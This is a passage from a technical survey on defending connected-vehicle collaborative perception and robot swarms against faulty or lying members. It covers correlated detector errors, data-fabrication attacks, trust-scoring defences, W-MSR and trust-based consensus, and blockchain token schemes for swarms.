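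The best protection against colluders is still to require f + 1 matching reports about any spot the receiver can't see, however high the reporters' trust scores. At least one of them will then be honest, but an honest report can still be wrong.

### Mistakes that honest cars share

Suppose five honest cars can all see a spot, and each is wrong about it 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

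$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{5-k} \approx 0.0012,$$

or about 0.12%. Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from situations that fool every car at once, such as an unusual trailer that their common detector never learned to recognise. The majority is wrong in all of those cases, plus another 0.03% in which separate errors happen to coincide. The total is about 2%, or 17 times as high. Adding observers doesn't help much. With nine of them, the figure for independent errors falls to 0.003%, but the shared 2% remains.

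Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between neural networks' errors on the same images. It is 0 if the networks err independently and 1 if they always err together. For two networks trained on the same images, the correlation was 0.71 on handwritten letters and about 0.74 on small photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Giving them different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference.

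Voting therefore helped less than it would have if the errors had been independent. Five networks that each recognised about 91% of the letters reached 92% by majority vote. With independent errors, they would have reached more than 99% by the paper's own formula, although the paper prints 96%. Giving the networks different viewing angles helped more. When each of five networks saw a three-dimensional digit from a different direction, the correlation between their errors fell to about 0.24. Each network was right about 75% of the time and the majority 82% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors had been independent.

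In the five-car example, the 2 shared percentage points correspond to a correlation of 0.39, which falls between these two results. Even with a correlation of 0.25, the majority would be wrong about 1.3% of the time under the same simple model. These experiments used small classification tasks, not driving detectors, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to physically different sensors such as cameras, LiDAR and radar. But connected cars that share features usually run the same detector, trained on the same data, so they may differ mainly in viewing angle.

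Training the networks to disagree was a poor remedy. When Gottschalk and colleagues added a mild penalty for shared errors, the joint accuracy of two networks rose by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but lowered the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

It is also hard to prove that shared errors are rare. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames to show directly that a perception system is much safer than a human driver. Two fully independent subsystems, either of which can catch what the other misses, would reduce that to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between their errors would raise it to 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as many frames as testing the whole system directly.

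Designers can at least measure how much the errors of particular detectors overlap. *Differences in Detection* (2026) proposes sorting the labelled objects in a dataset by which of two detectors found them, which shows the objects that both missed. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) defines a score based on the share of wrong detections common to every detector in a set. A good score doesn't guarantee a sound majority vote, because an error shared by only three of five detectors wins the vote but doesn't count toward the score.

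Mixing sensor types reduces some shared errors, since radar still measures distance when sunlight blinds a camera. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that this mix may not be enough when a fault affects several sensors at once or corrupts the data before the system combines it, such as when software freezes a frame. A cautious receiver would give two cars with the same detector and a similar viewpoint less than two full votes.

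### The only car that can see

Suppose only A can see the pedestrian at the corner. A rule that requires two matching reports will always discard A's warning, even though sharing is meant to provide this kind of information. Defences that compare whole feature maps can also penalise A for having a map that differs from the rest, because they don't account for which cars could see the corner.

Methods that account for visibility, such as MATE and SABER, don't count the blocked cars' silence as evidence against A. But they can't settle a dispute between A and one liar who claims a clear view of an empty corner. Liu and colleagues, who designed SABER, add that a car can have a place in view and still observe it inaccurately.

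In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026), the same four researchers, Liu, Wang and colleagues, measured how much detection worsens when a group loses one honest car. They removed one car's data from every frame of OPV2V scenes with two to five connected cars. Average precision fell by 0.05 with one detection system and by 0.10 to 0.11 with three others, because the remaining cars detected some objects less well or not at all.

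The receiver doesn't have to believe A in order to act on the warning. Suppose that a pedestrian is at such a corner 1% of the time. An honest car detects a pedestrian with probability 0.9 and reports a non-existent one with probability 0.01. One reporter in 20 is a liar who always reports a pedestrian. A pedestrian report then has probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.905 if someone is there, and 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595 if not. After one such report, the probability that someone is there is

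$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.905}{0.01 \times 0.905 + 0.99 \times 0.0595} \approx 0.13.$$

The report is probably false, but a 13% chance of hitting someone is a good reason to slow down. An unconfirmed report that the corner is empty should not have the same influence, because acting on it if it is false could kill someone. But a single liar can then slow traffic at every blind corner. Receivers can limit this by checking the corner with their own sensors as they pass and lowering the liar's score, but each will already have slowed down once.

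An attacker can also look for places where no honest car can contradict it. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to find such places from the data that cars exchange. CAD made this easier because its occupancy maps also reveal what each car can't see.

The test used 300 simulated scenes with ghost objects and 300 with removed ones, each with three to five connected cars. CAD's defence success rate for ghosts was 83.5% against an earlier attack that didn't search for gaps, but 32.0% against the new one. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 9.1%. For removed objects, the success rate fell only from 90.1% to 78.2%, because the attacker can't choose where a real car is. ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and GCP stopped only 12% to 18% of ghosts under either attack.

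When the attack continued for three more frames, CAD's success rate against these ghosts recovered to 63.2%, probably because the gaps shift as cars move. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the honest cars' combined coverage limits the attack. A receiver that waits for an unconfirmed object to persist before braking hard would therefore be harder to fool, but it would also respond later to a genuine warning. During the first few frames, it can't tell a ghost in a gap from an honest report by the only car that can see that spot.

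### Lies smaller than the noise

Even when several honest cars can see an object, a lie about it can be too small for a defence to detect. CAD, for example, ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. If an attacker reports a 4.5-metre-long car half a metre to the side of its true position, the false box extends beyond the real car by 2.25 square metres, so CAD does not flag it.

A position error of half a metre can also make a car that is staying in its lane seem to be cutting in. A designer may think such an error harmless, since *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) uses about 1 metre, half the width of a lane, as its benchmark for errors that typically cause safety violations. But driving software also uses changes in position to work out where a car is going. If a car's reported position moves half a metre sideways between two sweeps a tenth of a second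 apart, the car appears to be moving sideways at 5 metres per second. Tracking software smooths out much of this jump, but the prediction software then projects what remains two seconds ahead.

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tested this with shifts of at most half a metre per frame over three frames. They counted a case as dangerous if the predicted path of the shifted car came within 3 metres of the receiver, close enough to trigger emergency braking. In simulated scenes from OPV2V, this happened in 25% to 50% of cases when the attacker had full knowledge of the prediction software or practised on a different predictor, and in 19% to 28% when the attacker had less precise information. In the real recordings of V2X-Real, it happened in 7% to 11% of cases.

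They then ran the attack in the CARLA simulator with a receiver that reacted to what it perceived. In 9 of 12 runs on a clear road, the receiver braked for a car that was not changing lanes, losing about half its speed within a second on average. In another 10 runs, the attacker shifted a stopped car out of the receiver's lane. The receiver braked late in 4 of these, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst run, it had 0.1 seconds left and could not stop. The attacker was the only reporter in these runs, so no honest car could help correct the position.

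Existing defences detected at most 13% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and in most tests they did little better than chance. They missed most of the attacks because the false data changed only about 50 of the roughly 140,000 locations in each feature map. LUCIA's average trust score for the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose PoseGuard, which checks individual objects. The receiver first selects objects whose predicted paths come close to its own, then keeps those whose position in the joint result differs from what its own sensors show. For each of these, it compares the cars' features only inside that object's box, where a small change stands out. PoseGuard caught 58% to 84% of the attacks on OPV2V and about half of those on V2X-Real, again with a false-positive rate of 5%. It also raised an alarm in all 22 simulator runs.

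PoseGuard works mainly because attackers make their false features unusually strong to outweigh the honest ones. In single-frame tests on V2X-Real, with shifts of up to 2 metres, the full attack moved the box to roughly the intended place in 76% of cases, and attacks of normal strength did so in 58%. PoseGuard caught 81% of the full attacks but only 9% of those at normal strength. On that dataset, an attacker could avoid most detection by using normal-strength features, with a modestly lower success rate.

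A simpler defense is for the receiver to use its own measurement of any object it sees clearly, since the attack works on nearby, visible cars. Zhang and colleagues consider this but say it is still unclear how to do it reliably without losing shared data about hidden objects.

### Turning the defence on an honest car

All the attacks described so far involve a false report. In an attack that Liu and colleagues call TrustFlip, every car is honest and every message is genuine. The attacker puts an object on the road that LiDAR detectors recognise as a car from some directions but not from others. One car, the victim, does not detect it, while the rest report it. The defence treats the victim as if it were hiding a real object, and reduces its influence or excludes it.

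They tested this by adding such objects to OPV2V and V2X-Real scenes, assuming that the attacker knew the detector and the defence. The table shows how often each defence treated the honest victim as suspect, using the object that worked best in each case. The second column gives the rate with an ordinary car in the same place, and the last shows the effect of masking disputed regions, a countermeasure described below.

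| Defence and dataset | Ordinary car | TrustFlip object | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, OPV2V | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| MATE, V2X-Real | 27.8% | 55.2% | 24.6% |
| MADE, OPV2V | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| CAD, OPV2V | – | 50.8% | 0.5% |
| LUCIA, OPV2V | 31.7% | 39.1% | 8.3% |

The rates measure different things. MATE's rate is the share of ten-frame scenes in which the victim's trust score ended below a threshold, while the others are shares of single frames. For CAD, a success means only that CAD reported a conflict where the object stood. The often-quoted 87.76% is the highest result, and about 13 percentage points of it would have occurred with an ordinary car.

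The effect on detection was smaller. AP fell by at most 0.06 across the full benchmark, and by up to 0.13 in scenes chosen to suit the attacker. The rate of false blame did not predict the loss well. The largest drop on the full benchmark occurred with LUCIA, when the attacker used an object that raised LUCIA's rate of blaming the victim by only about one percentage point. An attacker gains most by choosing a victim that sees something no other reporter can, such as A at the corner.

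The physical evidence is more limited. Liu and colleagues built two full-size prototypes by hand and scanned them on a closed road with all vehicles stationary. A standard detector recognised both as vehicles from the side but not from behind. The researchers didn't test a defence with moving connected cars around a real object.

### Sensitivity and correct blame

The more strongly a defence reacts to a disagreement about one object, the more easily TrustFlip can make it treat an honest car as untrustworthy. ROBOSAC was mostly unaffected because it compares whole lists of boxes, which one missing box barely changes. For the same reason, it misses a liar who hides one car. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues made LUCIA average its features over larger areas, it wrongly treated the victim as untrustworthy less often, but only because the averaging removed the detail needed to catch a small lie.

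Adjusting a threshold can't remove this trade-off, because an honest car that fails to detect an object and a hostile car that hides it both send a report with the object missing. The size of the disagreement is the same, so it doesn't show who is to blame. In MATE, a car's correct reports about other objects can hide a lie, but they also protect an honest car that is wrong about one object. SABER's separate scores remove that protection. Liu and colleagues published SABER five months after TrustFlip but didn't test it against such objects. SABER would probably be more exposed than MATE, since it is designed to detect a lasting contradiction about a single object.

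The proposed countermeasure, TrustReflect, relies on the victim being able to detect the dispute too. Each car applies the defence's test to its own data. With MATE, for example, it compares the objects it tracks with those in the combined picture. If it finds a suspicious mismatch, it marks that region as uncertain in its next message, and the receivers leave the region out when they calculate the car's trust score. The method needs no retraining and adds only one field to each message.

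Masking cut the rate of false blame by 35% to 100%, depending on the defence and the object. MATE still blamed the victim in 28.6% of OPV2V scenes, more than twice its rate with an ordinary car and no masking.

A liar could also mark a region as uncertain to avoid blame. Liu and colleagues reply that receivers would ignore its data for that region, so it couldn't insert a ghost there. But it could still withhold a real car without penalty. Masking might also help a different liar. If B's ghost enters the combined picture and A doesn't see it, A may mark the place as uncertain, which removes its evidence against B from the trust calculation. The tests of TrustReflect had no lying reporters, so they don't show how much it reduces the ability to catch real lies.

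The receiver can avoid part of the problem by responding to a reported object before deciding which car to blame. If one car reports an object at the corner and another with a clear view reports nothing, the receiver can slow down at once without changing either car's trust score. It can lower a car's score later if other reports also contradict that car about other objects and from other directions. An honest car would then lose very little trust over a single deceptive object, but a dishonest car would also lose very little over a single lie.

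## Reaching a common estimate without a central receiver

In the methods described so far, a single receiver combines the reports and acts on the result. But robots that must meet at one place, or vehicles that must drive at the same speed, need a common value, and often none of them can receive messages from all the others.

Suppose five robots are spread along a corridor and must agree on a meeting point, measured in metres from the entrance. Each hears only robots up to two places away. A proposes 20, B 24, C 28 and D 26. E, at the far end, is faulty and always sends 60.

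### Ordinary averaging

In the simplest method, averaging consensus, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values:

$$x_i(t+1) = w_{ii}\,x_i(t) + \sum_{j \in N_i} w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of robots that robot *i* hears, and the weights add up to 1. If every robot follows the rule and the network is connected, their estimates all converge to a weighted average of their starting values.

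E breaks this by never changing its value, which a stuck sensor is enough to cause. With equal weights, C moves from 28 to 31.6 in the first round and D from 26 to 34.5. A doesn't hear E, but it hears C, so its value also starts to climb. After about 35 rounds, all four honest robots are within a metre of 60. A single robot can lead the whole network arbitrarily far from its starting values just by not cooperating (Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2022, *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*).

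### W-MSR: discarding extremes locally

The Weighted Mean Subsequence Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, applies the idea of the trimmed mean in every robot at every round. The designer chooses F, the number of bad members to withstand. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, give the steps:

1. The robot sorts the values it has received, together with its own.
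2. It discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

A robot never discards its own value, and it doesn't need to know the network's shape or which neighbour is lying. With F = 1 and equal weights, the first two rounds in the corridor go as follows.

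| Robot | Start | Discards | After round 1 | Discards | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 28 | 22 | 26 | 23.5 |
| B | 24 | 20, 28 | 25 | 22, 27 | 25.5 |
| C | 28 | 20, 60 | 26 | 22, 60 | 26 |
| D | 26 | 24, 60 | 27 | 25, 60 | 26.5 |

C and D discard E's 60 each time, and the gap between the highest and lowest honest values shrinks from 8 metres to 5 and then to 3. The robots also discard honest values, which slows their convergence.

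W-MSR is designed to keep the final value between the lowest and highest honest starting values, here 20 and 28. It doesn't recover the honest average. Pirani and colleagues explain that no method can do so in general, because E could pick a false starting value, then follow the rule perfectly and shift the result without anyone being able to detect it.

### Why a well-connected network can stay split

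Suppose eight honest robots are split evenly between two rooms. Robots in the same room all hear one another, and each robot also hears exactly one robot in the other room. The four in the first room hold the value 10, and the four in the second hold 20.

With F = 1, every robot in the first room receives 10, 10, 10 and 20, and discards the 20. Every robot in the second room discards the 10. The estimates never change, even though no robot is lying. Ordinary averaging would have brought the two rooms to a common estimate.

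The usual measure of connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would cut the network in two. It does not reveal this problem, since here it is four, or half the team. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) uses this example to show that W-MSR needs a different property. Eight one-way links join the two rooms, but no robot hears from enough robots in the other room to keep any of their values after trimming.

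The property is called r-robustness. A group is r-reachable if at least one of its members hears from r or more members outside the group. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups that don't overlap, at least one is r-reachable. The two-room network is only 1-robust.

W-MSR brings the honest members to a common value within their starting range if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and each honest member has at most F bad neighbours. The main step of the proof compares the honest members with the highest value to those with the lowest. One of these two groups must contain a member with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. Suppose it is the group with the highest value. At most F of these neighbours are bad, so at least F + 1 are honest and hold lower values. The member discards at most F values below its own, so at least one lower value stays in its average and pulls it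 down.

A weaker condition, (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, is enough when the whole network has at most F bad members and each sends the same value to everyone. Papers in this field call such members malicious, and reserve "Byzantine" for those that may also send different values to different neighbours. The condition holds if, for any two non-overlapping groups, either all members of one group hear at least F + 1 members outside their own group, or at least F + 1 members across the two groups do.

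| Bad members | What they may do | Network W-MSR needs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most F among each honest member's neighbours | Send different values to different neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust | Sufficient |
| At most F in total | Send false values, but the same to everyone | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |

The corridor network is (2, 2)-robust, so it withstands E as long as E sends the same value to all its neighbours. It isn't 3-robust, because every member of an r-robust network has at least r neighbours and A has only two. If E could send C and D different values, the theorem would not guarantee that the network withstands it.

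### Building a network that is robust enough

Zhang and colleagues proved that checking whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so no efficient general method is known. Moving robots keep changing their network, which makes the check even harder. Designers therefore look for layouts whose robustness follows from how they are built.

Usevitch and Panagou arrange the members in a ring in which each one hears the k members before it. This network is at least k/2-robust (rounded up), whatever the size of the team. Each member must hear five others to withstand one bad neighbour, and nine to withstand two. A network of n members can be at most n/2-robust (rounded up), so meeting the (2F + 1) condition takes at least 4F + 1 members. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) looks for networks that reach this maximum with as few links as possible.

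Robots often share out work by each taking the area closer to it than to any other robot. Saulnier and colleagues prove that if each robot talks to the robots whose areas border its own, the network is (2, 2)-robust and withstands one malicious member. If each robot also talks to its neighbours' neighbours, the network becomes (3, 3)-robust and withstands two. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, similarly let robots relay values over several hops, which lowers the connectivity that W-MSR requires.

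More links can also do harm. Saulnier and colleagues simulated 100 robots with F set to 1, although two of the robots didn't cooperate. On the sparser network the honest robots still agreed on a safe value, probably because none of them had both bad robots as neighbours. On the denser network they converged to one bad robot's value. Extra links give honest robots more honest values, but also let each bad robot reach more of them, so they help only if F is large enough.

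### Positions are harder than single numbers

The obvious way to agree on a meeting point on a floor is to run W-MSR separately on each of its two coordinates. Suppose three honest robots stand on a straight diagonal walkway at (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0), and a lying fourth robot reports (0, 0). All four hear one another, and F = 1.

For the first coordinate, the middle robot holds 5 and receives 0, 10 and 0. It discards the 10 and one of the zeros, then averages 5 and 0 to get 2.5. The second coordinate works out the same way, so the robot's new position is (2.5, 2.5), about 3.5 metres off the walkway. Both coordinates lie between 0 and 10, as the theorem guarantees, but that only keeps the result inside a square around the honest robots, with the walkway as one diagonal.

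The stronger goal is to stay within the convex hull of the honest positions, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. To do this, each robot looks for a safe point, which lies in the hull of every set of n − f reports. One of those sets contains only honest reports, so the point must lie in the honest hull. On the walkway the only safe point is (5, 5). Each robot moves part of the way towards its safe point, then repeats the process.

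Safe points don't always exist. If three reports form a triangle and any one may be false, a safe point would have to lie on all three sides, which is impossible. Four reports are enough in the plane. In three dimensions, the four faces of a tetrahedron have no common point, so tolerating one false report requires five reports. In general, with d coordinates and up to f false reports, a safe point is certain to exist only if there are at least (d + 1)f + 1 reports.

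Vaidya and Garg proved in 2013 that this carries over to agreement. If everyone can hear everyone and the members work in synchronised rounds, exact agreement on a point in the honest hull is possible if and only if

$$n \ge \max\bigl(3f+1,\; (d+1)f+1\bigr).$$

The 3f + 1 is the bound for agreement through unsigned messages. When messages can take arbitrarily long, members can only get as close to one another as they like, and this requires

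$$n \ge (d+2)f+1,$$

a bound that Mendes and Herlihy also proved that year. The extra f arises because a member can't wait for more than n − f reports, since f members may never send one, and f of those that arrive may still be false. For one liar, agreeing on a point in the plane takes four members with synchronised rounds and five without. In three dimensions it takes five and six.

Safe points become hard to compute as the number of coordinates grows. Pirani and colleagues describe a method that reaches the maximum f in two and three dimensions, but in higher dimensions it guarantees a safe point only for f below about n/d².

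### Dropping the preset F

Huang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds*, replace trimming with a running total of each neighbour's deviations. In every round, a member takes the median of its neighbours' values, coordinate by coordinate, and measures each neighbour's distance from it. It then multiplies that neighbour's old total by a forgetting factor and adds the new distance. The neighbour's weight in the average falls in proportion to its total and reaches zero if the total is large enough.

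The method doesn't need F as an input and avoids the computation that safe points require. The convergence proof assumes that each honest member has more honest neighbours than bad ones and that the honest members form a connected network. Huang and colleagues aim for the honest members to agree, which doesn't by itself keep the agreed value in the honest hull.

The two-room example meets both assumptions, and its outcome depends on η, which controls how fast the weight falls. Each robot's median is its own room's value, so in the first round its one neighbour in the other room differs from that median by 10 metres. If η is above about 0.033 per metre, that neighbour immediately gets zero weight and the two rooms' estimates stay apart, as they do under W-MSR. A smaller η keeps some weight on that neighbour but also leaves liars with more influence. The method doesn't need F as an input, but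 choosing η still means deciding how much weight to give outliers.

### Evidence from the radio channel

All these methods evaluate members by the values they send, and all can tolerate only a limited number of liars. To be sure of agreeing, the honest members need the 3f + 1 bound to hold and the number of Byzantine members to be less than half of the network's connectivity. Tolerating more liars requires evidence other than the messages' contents.

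In *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015) take this evidence from the Wi-Fi signal itself. A signal reaches the receiver both directly and by bouncing off walls and objects, so the power arriving from each direction forms a pattern that depends on where the transmitter is. The receiver measures this pattern, or fingerprint, by turning on the spot while it listens, which makes an ordinary radio act like a large array of antennas. A sender could try to look like several robots by varying its power, so the receiver uses the ratio of the signals at two antennas, which cancels out the transmission power.

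Each sender then gets a confidence value α between 0 and 1. α is close to 0 if the sender's fingerprint matches another sender's, which suggests one radio using two names, or if the signal comes from a direction that doesn't fit the sender's claimed position. Honest senders get a value close to 1 on average.

In indoor tests with two flying robots as receivers and ten ground robots as senders, the method detected 96% of the fake identities. When the flying robots used α to decide where to hover to cover the ground robots, they ended up on average 3 centimetres from the best positions, even when more than 75% of the identities were fake. Gil and colleagues assume that every attacker has a single antenna and that the receivers are honest.

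Noisy signals make any such guarantee probabilistic. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) notes that if an attacker copies an existing member's identity, the copies share that member's digital signature, and uses this to get a guarantee that holds with certainty.

### Agreeing when most neighbours are hostile

Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, worked out what such signals make possible. Each message from neighbour *j* to member *i* comes with a trust observation $\alpha_{ij}$, and member *i* keeps the sum

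$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \left(\alpha_{ij}(k) - \tfrac12\right).$$

Members only collect observations for a chosen number of rounds. Then they start averaging, using only neighbours whose sum is currently zero or more.

Yemini and colleagues prove that the honest members reach a common value with probability 1, even if the number of attackers exceeds half the network's connectivity. The honest members need only form a connected network, so the single links between the two rooms would be enough. The result can differ from what the honest members would have agreed on alone, but the difference is bounded and shrinks exponentially as the initial waiting period gets longer.

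The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that their expected value is above ½ for honest neighbours and below ½ for hostile ones. If the expected value for a hostile neighbour is ½ − c, the chance of still trusting it after m observations is at most $e^{-2mc^2}$. For an expected value of 0.4, this bound is 14% after 100 observations and 0.005% after 500.

The method depends on the assumption about averages. Radio fingerprints satisfy it for fake identities and false positions, but not for a robot that uses its own name, reports its true position and lies about what it sees, because that robot's fingerprint is genuine. B is such a robot in the left-turn example, so its α would average above ½ and the honest members would keep trusting it.

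### Results from 2025

The waiting period is a practical weakness, since members don't know how long is long enough. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, let members start at once but hold on to their own starting values at first:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_t\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_t)\times(\text{average over itself and the neighbours it trusts}).$$

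The parameter $\lambda_t$ starts near 1 and decays to 0 as the trust observations accumulate. Slower decay brings the result closer to what the honest members would have agreed on alone, but agreement takes longer.

The simulation had two platoons of ten honest vehicles merging and agreeing on a speed between 0 and 40, while ten hostile vehicles always sent 40. Every honest vehicle had two honest and two hostile neighbours. W-MSR's guarantee for two hostile neighbours requires a 5-robust network, in which each vehicle has at least five neighbours, but these vehicles had only four. The simulated trust observations wrongly suggested that a hostile vehicle was honest about 40% of the time, and that an honest vehicle was hostile about 35% of the time.

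With a wait of 100 rounds, the older method almost always ended more than 0.1 from the right speed. With 200 rounds it rarely did, and Ballotta and colleagues tuned their own method to fail about as often. Their method's average error was 0.027, against 0.14 for the older method. In the failed runs, the average error was 0.58 for their method and 4.1 for the older one. At ten messages a second, 200 rounds take 20 seconds. The simulation drew its trust values from a formula, and no messages were lost or delayed. Someone also has to choose the decay rate for the whole team in advance.

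On-off attacks are a problem here too. Suppose honest neighbours score 0.7 on average, and an attacker scores 0.3 when it attacks and 0.7 when it doesn't. If it attacks in a quarter of the rounds, it averages 0.6, so a fixed threshold of ½ never excludes it.

In *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025), each member excludes any neighbour whose total trust is too far below that of the neighbour it currently trusts most. The allowed gap grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{t \ln t}$ after t rounds. Chance differences between honest neighbours grow more slowly, so they eventually stay within the allowed gap. The attacker's total trust in the example falls behind by 0.1 per round on average and exceeds the allowed gap after about 650 rounds, which is more than a minute at ten messages a second.

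Akgün and colleagues prove that every honest member eventually classifies all its neighbours correctly if the attackers strike often enough. The attack rate may even fall towards zero, as long as it falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. The honest members then agree, but the agreed value can lie outside the range of their starting values because the attackers influence the average until they are excluded. W-MSR prevents this, but it requires a denser network and a limit on the number of attackers.

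## Robot swarms with false reporters: the experiments

Most of the evidence for the methods in the previous section comes from theorems and simulations. Swarm robotics, the study of large groups of simple robots without a leader, also includes tests on physical robots, and many of these tests use the same task.

### The tile task

Small wheeled robots wander at random over a floor of black and white tiles. Each has a sensor that reads the colour of the tile below it, and robots exchange estimates when they pass close to one another. They must agree on the share of white tiles, which is often 25%.

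The experimenter knows the right answer, so it is easy to measure how far a lie moves the result. Honest robots also disagree because of sampling noise, especially early on. A robot's estimate typically misses the true share by about 10 percentage points after 20 independent tiles and by about 4 after 100.

In the experiments in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), robots could communicate over only 10 centimetres, so contact was sparse. A robot was in contact with an average of 0.24 others in a swarm of eight and 0.91 in a swarm of 24. W-MSR, which discards extreme values locally, needs two or three neighbours at a time to withstand even one liar. Strobel and colleagues concede that a single robot could measure the floor alone, but if that robot were faulty, the fault would go undetected.

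### Voting on the commoner colour

Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018), in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, began with the simpler problem of deciding which of two floor colours is more common. They simulated 20 robots on a floor that was 34% black. Half started with the opinion "white" and half with "black". In the older methods they used for comparison, a robot estimates how common its preferred colour is, broadcasts that colour for longer the more common it seems, and then adopts the opinion of a random neighbour or of the majority around it. Up to nine robots were false reporters, which always voted black and claimed to have seen only black.

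In the new version, the robots recorded their votes on a shared ledger, and a program on the ledger chose each robot's next opinion by the same rules. If a robot voted for a colour other than the recorded one, the program ignored its votes for the rest of the run. This never excludes an honest robot, because honest robots vote for the recorded colour. The program detects votes that contradict the record, but not false reports about the floor.

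The chance of choosing white fell below one half with only a few false robots under the older methods, but with the ledger it stayed above one half for almost every number up to nine. The false robots evaded a third strategy, in which a robot changes its opinion only if another robot states a higher quality for its colour. They claimed a quality of 100%, so the program never required them to vote white and they never contradicted the record.

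The researchers stopped each run the first time all the honest robots agreed. Only an observer who knows which robots are lying can do this. Without this stop, the older methods always ended on the wrong colour when lying robots were present.

### What a shared ledger adds and costs

The ledger, or blockchain, is a list of signed messages grouped into blocks, and every robot keeps a copy. Each block contains a digest of the one before it, so if an old entry is altered, its block no longer matches the digest in the next. *Toychain* (Pacheco, Strobel and colleagues, 2024) describes a lightweight version for robots, in which appointed robots take turns adding blocks. A block counts for two points if its author was next in turn and one point otherwise. When two groups of robots meet after a separation, they keep the copy with the higher total and put any messages missing from it back in the queue.

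A smart contract is a program on the ledger. Every robot runs it on the same messages in the same order and gets the same result, so a false robot can't keep one neighbour believing it reported 0% and another believing it reported 25%. The contract can also charge tokens, a kind of digital money, for each report. The ledger prevents anyone from spending a token twice, so a robot can't gain influence by repeating itself, and an invented identity is useless without its own tokens. The ledger and tokens limit these kinds of cheating, but they don't show whether a report is true.

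The 2018 study used about 160 bytes per vote, compared with 2 bytes in the older voting methods, but storage is still manageable. In the 2023 study, a simulated swarm of 120 robots produced 73.6 megabytes of data in ten hours, and each robot sent about 2 kilobytes per second.

The delay is a more serious drawback. Robots need time to share new blocks before relying on them, and the 2018 contract used only opinions at least six blocks old, or about 102 seconds.

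### Staking tokens on a report

Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, compared smart contracts with classical consensus methods in a collective sensing task, where false robots can make agreement impossible for the classical methods. Studies of this period used small simulated swarms or ran the ledger on outside computers. The 2023 study put it on 24 physical robots, whose contract worked as follows:

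1. Every robot receives a small income in tokens, at intervals that grow exponentially.
2. A robot pays a deposit to send an estimate.
3. The contract rejects any estimate more than 10 percentage points from the current shared estimate.
4. Robots whose estimates pass earn tokens, and the others get nothing back.

Robots that keep sending false estimates soon run out of tokens. When nine of the 24 robots always reported 0% white, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when none did. A plain average would have been wrong by about 25 × 9/24, or 9.4 points. Agreement took longer when more robots sent false estimates, because the contract had fewer valid ones.

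Each physical setting had only five runs, but simulations gave similar results, including for robots that sent random numbers. With 120 simulated robots, a quarter of them false, the median error was below 3 points and agreement took less than twice as long as with eight robots.

The contract also penalised honest robots. In one long simulated run, two of them sent poor estimates early on, before they had read many tiles, and earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots.

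### How the acceptance rule fails

The 10-point rule compares each report with an estimate that false robots helped to produce. Suppose the first shared estimate is a plain average of one report from each robot, where honest robots report exactly 25% and false ones report 0%.

| False robots | First shared estimate | Distance of honest reports | Distance of false reports | The rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
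| 25% | 18.8% | 6.2 points | 18.8 points | Honest only |
| 37.5% | 15.6% | 9.4 points | 15.6 points | Honest only |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5 points | 12.5 points | Neither |
| 62.5% | 9.4% | 15.6 points | 9.4 points | False only |

The limit in this simple case is 40%, and the physical tests stopped at 37.5%.

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated a swarm that started with eight robots, half of them false, and then gained only honest ones. The false robots drove the shared estimate towards zero. The smart contract then accepted only reports close to zero, so it rejected every newcomer that reported the correct 25%, even though honest robots were in the majority from the first newcomer on. When the swarm instead started out healthy and a false robot joined every two minutes, the same rule still produced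 the right estimate.

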